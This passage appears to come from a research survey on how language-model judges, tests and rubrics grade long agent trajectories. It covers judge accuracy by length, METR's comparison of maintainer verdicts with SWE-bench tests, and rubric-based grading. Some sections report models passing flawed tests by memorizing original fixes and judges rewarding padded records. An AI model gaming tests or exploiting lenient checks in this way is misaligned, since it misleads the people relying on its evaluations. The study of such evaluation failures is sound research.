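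Judges can also report too many side effects. In AgentRewardBench, only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's side-effect warnings were correct, whichever version of the final page it was given.

### What AgentHorizon leaves open

AgentHorizon contains only near-misses by competent people, not runs in which an agent loops, crashes, stalls or drifts from the task. Lù and colleagues also didn't have two people label the same items independently, so nobody knows how often human reviewers would have disagreed.

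The benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of length. Lù and colleagues report accuracy by difficulty but not by number of steps, although they released the length of each recording. The median recording has 122 steps in the hard split and 118 in the easier one, so something other than length must account for most of the difference in difficulty.

The recordings contain many steps but cover little human working time, about 12 minutes on average (166 hours over 850 recordings). The computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are more demanding. They take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average. Many of those runs would exceed the direct judges' limit of 300 steps.

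### Judges that can inspect the environment

The tools in AgentHorizon only let a judge reopen a fixed recording. If a judge could open the company's address book, it would find 312 addresses in the "Customers" group and could reject the run with certainty.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested judges with this kind of access on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. For tasks involving files, databases and office documents, they replayed the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment and let the judge inspect the result. For research tasks, the judge could browse the web to check the agent's claims. They scored the judges by F1, which is high only if most of the trajectories a judge passes are successes and the judge passes most of the successes.

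Access raised the F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. With access, DeepSeek scored higher than every model tested without access, the best of which was Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. GPT-5-mini gained most on presentations, from 45.1 to 76.3, and least on databases, from 65.5 to 67.3. There were only 42 presentation trajectories, so the size of that gain is uncertain. But the overall gains are more consistent than those in AgentHorizon, probably because the tools supplied evidence that the trajectory lacked.

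Judges with access still made mistakes, mostly in interpreting what they found. Shi and colleagues attributed about 56% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks to misreading what a tool returned and 37% to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge found seven pairs of duplicates and saw that the agent had left one copy of each in the original folder. It considered the correct reading of the instruction, but called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the run. Access also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

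*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit rules for which evidence counts. Its judge treats the trajectory, the current screen and the saved data as separate sources. If an agent edits a note, the action log shows that it typed the text, and a new screenshot may show the text, but only the stored file shows whether the agent saved it. The judge can use an agent's claim to have finished to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the judge can abstain.

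On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA passed 7.7% of the failures, while a judge that used only the supplied observations passed 15.4%. On tasks in scientific software, the rates were 5.4% and 24.8%. Two features of the test favour VeriCUA. It abstained on 18% of the phone tasks and 30% of the scientific ones, and Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as rejections, which can only lower the share of failures passed. The reference verdicts also came from test scripts, and on the phone tasks VeriCUA could read all the stored data that the scripts used.

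Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on recordings without access to the machine. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, the recordings were not enough to judge 23% of the runs. For those runs, VeriCUA used the verdict a model had given after reading the recording once.

This kind of access is easiest to arrange in a test environment that can be copied and reset. Shi and colleagues excluded tasks with unstable screens and questions whose answers change quickly, such as current prices. Outside a test environment, replaying the price-list job would send the email again. A judge could still read the address book without replaying anything, but it couldn't learn from the company's computers what the retail customers thought of the email.

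### The cost of a human verdict

Human review is slow even when the recordings are short. The company that supplied AgentHorizon's annotators reported 1.70 hours per recording for a first review, 0.25 for checking the type of failure and 1.20 for a second review. The total is 3.15 hours for a recording of about 12 minutes, roughly 16 times its length, though a single check would be quicker. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, the full review would cost $63 per recording, while GPT-5.5 with tools cost about 40 cents. Including the four hours spent creating each recording, the whole project took 6,077.5 hours, about three times the original estimate.

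This work didn't settle every case. The annotators had made 850 recordings specifically to satisfy their instructions, but Lù and colleagues dropped 327 of them (38%) as examples of success because reviewers had raised concerns that nobody could resolve. This suggests how often a careful reader of a long record may be left in doubt.

People also overlook failures. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge runs, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their own verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but Rosset and colleagues report that its reasons identified failures the annotators had missed.

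Different guidelines can lead to different verdicts on the same run. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of one model's runs on one set of tasks. But when Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, they considered 8 of them failures.

Test scripts that supply the reference verdict often make the opposite error and fail runs that succeeded. The official scripts passed only 55.9% of the successful runs in AgentRewardBench. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers rechecked runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, had failed. One found 37 successes and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Any judge that passed those 34 runs lost precision on the benchmark, although both researchers also counted them as successes.

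## Measured judge accuracy on longer and shorter trajectories

*AgentHorizon* compares scores on easier and harder recordings, so it doesn't show whether a judge does worse on a 300-step recording than on a 60-step one. Most other studies that compared judges on longer and shorter records found lower accuracy on the longest ones, but those records usually differed from the short ones in more than length.

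### Two trajectories in one prompt

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same request and tools, and the judge has to pick the better one, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs cover carrying out a plan, recovering from an error, refusing a harmful request, and handling requests for which the agent's tools are useless or missing.

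A language-model judge read both trajectories in one prompt. A scalar reward model, which is trained to output a single number for quality, scored each trajectory separately, and the higher-scoring one counted as its choice. The best evaluator, Qwen-Plus, averaged only 70.0% accuracy.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. The language-model judges' accuracy fell the most. The pattern was different when Wang, Hu and colleagues sorted the same pairs by number of turns.

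| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges were more accurate on the longest pairs than on the shortest. The scalar models ended up close to chance, but their accuracy also peaked at 16 to 20 turns.

Both results can be true, partly because turns and tokens measure different things. One turn may be a short reply, and another may contain several pages of tool output. The drop above 32,000 tokens was also probably measured on few pairs. The longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, so a prompt can pass 32,000 only if it contains two long trajectories. In four of the benchmark's seven splits, even the two longest trajectories together total fewer than 32,000 tokens. In the other three, an average pair has roughly 9,000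 to 13,000 tokens.

Wang, Hu and colleagues don't report how many pairs are in each token or turn bin. If the top bin held 30 pairs, a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 50% by chance about one time in ten.

The type of task also changes with length. Pairs about useless or missing tools average 2.2 turns and never exceed 13, so they probably make up most of the shortest bin and can't appear in the longest. The twelve general language models average 61.4% on these pairs and 66.9% on error recovery pairs, which include many of the long ones. Those averages are close to the 60.2% and 65.8% in the shortest and longest bins, so the apparent improvement with length may only reflect the change in task type. That change doesn't explain the peak at 16 to 20 turns, which is higher than the judges' average on any split that often produces runs of that length.

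Comparing only the planning pairs reduces this problem. The accuracies below are averages of the scores that Wang, Hu and colleagues report for each model.

| Planning pairs | Number of pairs | Mean turns | Mean tokens per trajectory | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user request, easy | 144 | 7.1 | 1,200 | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| Several requests, easy | 109 | 11.9 | 3,400 | 67.5% | 67.7% |
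| One user request, hard | 158 | 13.5 | 4,300 | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| Several requests, hard | 73 | 20.9 | 6,500 | 58.1% | 59.4% |

Here the judges' accuracy fell by almost 20 points between 7 turns and 21, at lengths far below 32,000 tokens. The drop varied a lot between models, with GPT-5 falling from 83.9% to 45.8% and Qwen-Plus from 84.6% to 68.8%. But the "hard" plans also have more complex constraints, so the judge had more to check. Small checking errors could compound to produce this decline even if the extra text did no harm.

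The reference answers are a further source of doubt, because a panel of language models supplied them. Two people checked 291 of the pairs, and their agreement was lowest on planning, with a κ of 0.71. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If the panel made more mistakes on long plans, some of the judges' apparent errors there were correct verdicts.

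### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models judge individual steps. People labelled all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong, and the models then labelled the same steps. The best model was Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, which lets it work through the problem in writing before it answers. It chose the same label as the people on 81.6% of steps (step accuracy). In 65.8% of trajectories, it marked the same first wrong step as the people or, like them, marked none (first-error accuracy).

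Fan and colleagues looked at the longest quarter of the trajectories in each of their four task collections. Depending on the model, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on these, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. They describe Gemini with reasoning as relatively stable, while the same model without reasoning got much worse. But they also write that every model declined, so even Gemini with reasoning may have lost 3.8 points on steps and 10.8 on first errors.

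Most people would not call these trajectories long. In HotpotQA, a collection of questions that take several searches to answer, 83 of the 250 trajectories have four or more steps and only 18 have eight or more, so about 70% of the trajectories in the "longest quarter" have four to seven steps. Trajectories are longest in τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations, but even there only about a fifth have 16 or more steps.

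The labelling rule may account for part of the loss in step accuracy on longer runs. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. If a judge overlooks an uncorrected error in step 3 and all later steps depend on that step, it gets three of five labels wrong in a five-step run and 13 of 15 in a 15-step run.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

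In several studies, the judge gets a failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a ten-step run and 1% in a hundred-step run, so lower scores on longer runs partly reflect the larger number of possible answers.

The usual test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. *DeFA* (2026) introduced a method that traces dependencies between steps and identified the exact step where the run went wrong in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the Who&When runs come from an agent system called CaptainAgent and have at most ten turns. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and average 52 turns, so comparing short and long runs in this set mostly means comparing two agent systems.

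The two DeFA groups avoid that problem, because all runs of more than ten turns come from Magentic-One. But the groups are very small. The percentages match 11 correct answers out of 24 and 5 out of 29.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) sorted failed runs by token count and tested a small model, Qwen-7B. Accuracy did not fall steadily with length in one of its two datasets, but in the other, the exact faulty step became particularly hard to find in very long runs.

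*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 much longer failed runs, with an average of 156 steps. The decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. Five existing methods, all using the same language model, found the exact step of the error in 2.8% to 13.2% of these runs, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues' own method found it in 24.1% of the runs. Their method first summarises segments of the log, then retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and any earlier instructions behind them.

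Zhang and colleagues caution that the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of length, since the tasks and agent systems also differ. The method made a large difference on software repairs. A model that read the whole log in one prompt found 1.6% of the errors, its worst result on any kind of task, while Zhang and colleagues' own method found 38.3%, its best.

Finding the error is harder than rejecting the work, as one of their examples shows. A travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered a two-night stay. The wrong figure remained through planning and checking, and a later correction to the food and activity budget didn't change it. A judge could compare the final itinerary with the price list and reject it without knowing that the mistake began at step 73. So a judge that scores low on naming the exact step wouldn't necessarily have passed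 the work.

People find this difficult too. Two annotators who independently examined the same LongRCA run chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Experts settled the disagreements, but a judge's answer may still be defensible when it differs from the official step.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on where the errors are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks and 15% of the time on a set of runs by a Qwen model. Some of these failures were omissions, where the agent gave up before doing something necessary, and it is debatable which step causes an omission. When the researchers told a judge to name the point where the agent gave up, the judge's accuracy rose to 85% on one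 set and 31% on another. If errors tend to be at the end of short runs and in the middle of long ones, a judge that favours the last step will seem to get worse as runs get longer.

### Naming the cause of a known failure

Wang, Bai and colleagues report a much more encouraging result on long tasks. They lengthened tasks in their benchmark, HORIZON, and asked a language-model judge why runs had failed. The judge's agreement with a human annotator on 40 failed runs was κ = 0.84. Agreement between two people who labelled a shared set of 40 failures was lower, at κ = 0.61. If chance alone would produce agreement on 20% of runs, those figures correspond to about 35 and 28 matching labels out of 40.

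This task was easier than grading. The judge was told that each run had failed, so it couldn't pass bad work. It chose from seven categories, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten instructions. The κ measures agreement on the category, not on the step where the error occurred, so in the hotel example a judge could correctly answer "false assumption" without finding step 73.

The result also provides little evidence about the effect of length, because there is only one figure for all 40 runs. The comparison with the judge used only one person's labels. A different annotator might have agreed with the judge less, given how often the two annotators disagreed with each other.

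### A preference for padded records

Length can also affect a verdict if the judge treats a longer record as better work. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test for this, in which the researcher adds useless, repeated steps to a correct trajectory and asks the judge to choose between the original and the padded copy. A judge that often chooses the padded copy is rewarding length.

KC defines this test for agent trajectories but reports results only for written answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%), with ten source answers per language. The paper's formula pads an answer by repeating a single sentence, which is a mild test compared with hundreds of redundant steps.

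In Plan-RewardBench, when no tool was useful, judges often marked down a direct answer and preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a similar bias.

A preference for longer trajectories would raise a judge's measured accuracy when the better trajectory is the longer one and lower it when the better trajectory is shorter. In most splits of Plan-RewardBench, the better and worse trajectories have almost the same average length, so always choosing the longer one would do little to raise a judge's accuracy.

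### What else changes with length

A researcher who selects long trajectories usually also selects more failures. In AgentProcessBench, failed runs on GAIA, a set of general research questions, averaged 7.8 steps, while successful runs averaged 4.0. All 20 GAIA runs with 16 or more steps failed. In one collection of tool-calling tasks, failed runs were shorter than successful ones, because a round there ends as soon as the agent stops calling tools, which often cuts failed runs short.

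The mix of good and bad runs can change a judge's score even if length has no effect on it. Suppose a judge correctly clears 85% of error-free runs and finds the first error in 45% of flawed runs, regardless of length. If 60% of all runs are error-free, its first-error accuracy is

$$0.60 \times 85\% + 0.40 \times 45\% = 69\%$$

If only 35% of the longest runs are error-free, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 59%. The judge's accuracy seems to drop ten points on long runs, about as much as the smallest drop Fan and colleagues report, even though its balanced accuracy is 65% in both cases.

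Long runs may also come from different models than short ones. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in eight combinations of language and region, found that success declined as runs got longer. Weaker models more often produced long runs that never reached a valid result. A judge could easily reject some of these runs, for instance if the agent keeps repeating an action that fails. Stronger models may leave subtler mistakes in their long runs. Depending on which models produced the long runs, judge accuracy could therefore appear to fall because of length when it doesn't, or a real effect of length could be hidden.

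Task difficulty is harder to correct for. A complicated request tends to take the agent more steps and also gives the judge more conditions to check. Comparing only failures by the same model would not separate the effect of the extra steps from the effect of the extra conditions.

### The same defect in records of different length

A cleaner experiment would put the same defect in records of different lengths. In the price-list job, for example, the agent emailed wholesale prices to retail customers. A researcher could prepare versions of that record with 24, 240 and 2,400 steps, keeping the wrong address group and the clue to the mistake the same and varying only the amount of correct work around the email.

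Each version would need a matching version in which the agent chose the right group. Otherwise, a judge that rejected every long record would appear to catch every defect. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which plants faults in the runs of a fixed agent, also notes that without such pairs, a researcher can credit a judge with detecting faults it didn't detect. It also records whether each fault is visible in what the judge receives. That matters here because a judge that gets only the last 30 screenshots might miss the email in the longest version only because those screenshots don't include it.

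The researcher would also have to separate length from the number of requirements. In one series, the extra steps could be harmless detours, such as opening the wrong folder and going back, with the instruction unchanged. In another, each extra set of steps could serve an additional requirement. If accuracy fell only in the second series, the cause would be the number of requirements to check rather than the length of the record. Moving the email to the beginning, middle and end of the record would show whether its position affects accuracy.

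To detect a fall in judge accuracy from 80% to 70% between shorter and longer trajectories, a researcher would need about 290 independent records at each length, assuming the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With 73 records per length, the number of pairs in the hardest planning split of Plan-RewardBench, the researcher could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more.

None of the following projects plants the same defect in matched records that range from a few steps to thousands, but researchers have already built several of the parts needed to do so. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures made by inserting a controlled error into successful runs and keeping only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause is known. According to Zhang and colleagues, these runs average only 7.5 steps. HORIZON lengthens tasks in a controlled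 way, and each longer set keeps all the shorter tasks, but it was designed to measure agents, not judges. KC's padding could supply the extra steps.

Wang, Hu and colleagues criticise earlier tests that artificially lengthened the text, because filler lacks the dependencies found in real agent work. An error that reappears in later steps is easier to find, and filler made of harmless detours would never repeat it. Even a well-run study that used only filler might therefore exaggerate how hard it is to find mistakes in long work.

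### From tens of steps to days of work

The word "long" in these studies covers records that are short by the standard of a job that lasts days.

| Benchmark | Size | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 runs | 7.5 steps |
| AgentProcessBench | 1,000 runs | 8.5 steps |
| Plan-RewardBench | 1,171 pairs | 10.6 turns |
| Who&When | 184 runs | 22 steps |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 runs | 156 steps |

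Benchmarks count steps differently, so the averages are only roughly comparable. The hypothetical database migration took about 3,000 steps, or 19 times the LongRCA average. In the longest planning split of Plan-RewardBench, a turn is about 250 tokens long. If each step of the migration were that long, its record would have around 750,000 tokens, more than 20 times the length at which judges' accuracy dropped sharply.

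The gap in human working time is even larger. The recordings in AgentHorizon average about 12 minutes. An engineer who spent two 40-hour weeks on the migration would have worked about 400 times as long.

Any accuracy figure for judges of such work is an extrapolation, and the method of judging would probably also change. In Plan-RewardBench and AgentProcessBench, the judge received the complete record at once. For a record of 750,000 tokens, a developer might instead use an agentic judge that searches for risky actions. On AgentHorizon, tools for searching the record helped some judges and hurt others, and these studies don't report how the benefit changes with length.

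Extrapolating from the existing data is risky, even to slightly longer trajectories. On the planning pairs in Plan-RewardBench, the accuracy of language-model judges fell by almost 20 points as the average length tripled from 7 to 21 turns. If accuracy fell another 20 points with each further tripling, it would reach chance at about 33 turns. Yet across all task types in the same benchmark, the judges scored 65.8% on pairs with 31 turns or more.

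## Tests and rubrics as stand-ins for the whole job

Once someone has reduced a job to results that a program can check, a test suite can grade a long run as easily as a short one, though a pass means only that those results are right.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes an agent that had to add a function to stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. The function had to cut a section out of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent's code did this correctly and passed the 26 test cases from the human version of the change. But the agent ignored a counting function the library already had and added unnecessary checks. Its own tests, documentation and formatting also fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the change usable.

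Passing tests show that code gives the right outputs for certain inputs, but little about how easily the next developer can change it or how well it fits the rest of the program. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes code changes that passed their tests but put a check in the wrong part of the program, suppressed more behaviour than necessary to remove one fault, or made an interface worse for the code that depends on it. Tests also miss side effects, such as a stray copy of the customer data in the migration example, unless someone wrote a check for them.

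Adding a standard code-quality score to the tests may not help much. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents tended to solve fewer later tasks when they built on agent code than on human code, and that such scores explained little of the difference. Some defects show up only several changes later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project in which an agent's change passed the tests for its own task and the next one, then broke unrelated work.

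### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code from before a fix, along with the text of the bug report or request. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others already pass and should keep passing.

In March 2026, METR compared this kind of grading with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, meaning added to their main code. METR didn't tell them where each patch came from. Its counts of test-passing AI patches add up to 265, so the other 31 are probably patches that had failed the tests, which METR used for a separate check.

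The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the highest score anyone could expect and divided every model's merge rate by it, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below the automated scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it (standard error 2.7).

The two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. The 68% comes from 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the adjusted gap would vary from 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

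Some rejections were about finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. But when METR applied this lower bar to the AI patches, their adjusted scores were still only about half their automated scores. The maintainers also had more serious objections than style, because some patches did not fix the reported problem and others broke unrelated code.

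Agents had one attempt at each problem, while a human developer usually revises a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers one benchmark and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. These limits weaken conclusions about the agents more than conclusions about the tests, because the tests had passed the patches that the maintainers rejected.

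The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

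Merge decisions can be wrong too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents claimed made software faster. On the main workload, 18 made the software faster and 9 brought no significant gain or made it slower. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

### Larger changes

METR's August 2025 study used bigger tasks, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

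| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| Average size of the human change | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Models | One | Five |
| Reviewers | METR's own staff | Project maintainers |
| Test-passing AI patches reviewed | 4 | 265 |
| Acceptable as they stood | None | About 39% |
| Missing tests counted against a patch | Yes | No |

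Based on this comparison, the gap between tests and reviewers may grow with the size of the task, plausibly because a larger change contains more decisions about structure, naming and documentation that the tests don't check. Suppose every 20 lines of test-passing code have an independent 3% chance of containing something a reviewer would refuse. A 20-line patch would then be acceptable 97% of the time, and a 500-line patch 47%.

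But only four of the 15 patches in the August study had passed the tests. If reviewers accepted 39% of patches that passed, regardless of size, they would reject all four about one time in seven. METR calls the two studies "not strictly comparable", and the earlier one had no group of human patches to show how strict its reviewers were. It used the projects stdlib-js and hypothesis, which have high standards for documentation and testing, so the same code might have been good enough elsewhere.

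The stricter rule on tests doesn't explain the difference. METR sorted the problems into five types: faulty core function, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other code weaknesses. All 15 patches had at least three types of problem, so each would still have had at least one if METR had ignored tests and formatting. The four that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task.

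The March study also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The estimate depends heavily on the standard of success, but the results don't show whether the gap widens on longer tasks. Most of the benchmark's problems fall within a narrow range of task times, and METR considers only the difference in level reliable. A better test would have the same maintainers review small and large patches from the same projects.

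### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's older o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark).

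In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left open. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description, so a correct solution would fail if the agent picked another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

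A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and correctly identified it as an addition in a later version of the software. On these problems, a higher score may reflect more memorization of the benchmark rather than better programming.

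METR found far fewer false rejects when it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a patch on only one of the 27 problems. Both results can be right, because a flawed test doesn't make every rejected patch correct, and a maintainer may turn down code that works. METR also didn't pick the patches at random. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, so the estimate depends partly on who does the audit and what they count as a flaw.

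OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 (27.4% of all tasks). Human engineers, five per task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

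Some of these flaws make a task easier to pass. The engineers chose overly lenient tests, which can let an incomplete solution pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because it guessed or remembered what they required.

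Comparing the 16% or the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified with the 30% for SWE-bench Pro doesn't show whether tests get worse or better as tasks get longer. The 59.4% covers only problems that a model kept failing. The 16% is accurate only if the other 362 problems are sound, but the audit didn't examine them, and any lenient tests among them would have been easy to miss because they don't cause failures. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI screened the whole public set and looked for lenient tests too. The benchmarks also differed before these audits, because engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

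### Rubrics that add up partial results

A rubric can give credit for unfinished work and cover qualities that are hard to test with a program. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early example, had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the replication of the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in pass-or-fail criteria. There are 8,316 of these criteria in total, or about 416 per paper. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

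Starace and colleagues first run the agent's code on a fresh machine. A language-model judge then grades each criterion separately, and the score of every branch is the weighted average of the items below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of an item and $w_i$ its weight. If a paper has two main contributions with weights 3 and 1, and the agent scores 40% on the first and 80% on the second, its overall score is 50%.

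The judge gets the paper, the rubric and the ten files it ranked as most relevant to the criterion. Using o3-mini, the judge had an F1 of 0.83 against expert verdicts, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading one attempt cost about $66, while a human expert would have needed tens of hours.

Averaging scores across criteria makes the grade less sensitive to a single checking error than requiring every criterion to pass. Suppose a judge gets 15% of the criteria wrong, independently of one another, and all criteria have equal weight. With 400 criteria, chance errors shift the score by only about 1.8 points (one standard deviation). But adding criteria doesn't remove bias. If an agent met 20% of the criteria, the judge would correctly pass 85% of those (17% of the total) and wrongly pass 15% of the rest (another 12%), so the agent would score 29% on average.

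An average can also hide a fatal mistake. If the migration met 49 of its 50 requirements and failed only by shortening the customers' notes, it would score 98%. Giving complete notes more weight would lower the score, but whoever wrote the rubric would have had to foresee that this requirement would matter.

Leaving out the parts that are expensive to check can change the results a lot. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. For one model, o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so one explained less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Even the full rubric checks only the code, its execution and its results, not whether another researcher could easily build on the work. The rubrics also depend on knowing the answer in advance. Each took several weeks to write with one of the original paper's authors,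 who already knew what the experiments had found.

### Agreement between judges and experts

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) used rubrics to grade agents on turning design files into websites and producing teaching videos, tasks that have no single right answer. For the websites, three language-model judges rated how the agent had worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for three commercial agent programs.

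| Criterion | Weight | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the design and exporting images | 30% | 3.40 | 3.52 | 2.95 |
| Recording colours, fonts and spacing | 25% | 2.88 | 2.64 | 1.66 |
| Structure of the components | 25% | 3.58 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| Building and checking the site | 20% | 3.21 | 2.97 | 3.45 |
| Overall | | 3.27 | 3.16 | 2.80 |

A high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Codex ranked above Gemini CLI, even though Codex deployed a site in only 21 of 34 runs and Gemini CLI deployed one in all 30. Another judge compared screenshots of the finished sites with the original designs, using eight criteria such as layout, colours and interaction. None of the twelve criteria covers security or whether a blind visitor could use the site.

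The three judges agreed moderately well when they used criteria written by experienced engineers, with an average κ of 0.60. On the same runs, κ was 0.46 with criteria written by a language model. Gupta and Chandwani attribute the improvement to the engineers' clearer wording, which refers to events a judge can find in the record. The engineers' version also had half as many criteria, which may explain part of the improvement.

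Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. On individual runs, their agreement with a human expert was barely better than chance, with a κ of 0.08 for the finished site and 0.06 for the way of working. The score for the way of working is a weak test of the judges, because the expert saw only the finished sites. The score for the finished site is more worrying, although it depends on one expert, and Gupta and Chandwani don't report how well a second would have agreed with the first. Averaged over many runs, the judges and the expert both ranked Gemini CLI last, but the expert had no clear preference between the other two agents.

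The results for the videos were similar. Human experts and the judge gave the same verdict in 52% of 275 comparisons between two versions of a chapter, while chance alone would have produced agreement in about 48% (κ = 0.08). Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polished production and too little to accurate content. The rubric included a criterion for technical accuracy, so listing a quality may not be enough if the judge can't assess it well.

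### Research without an answer key

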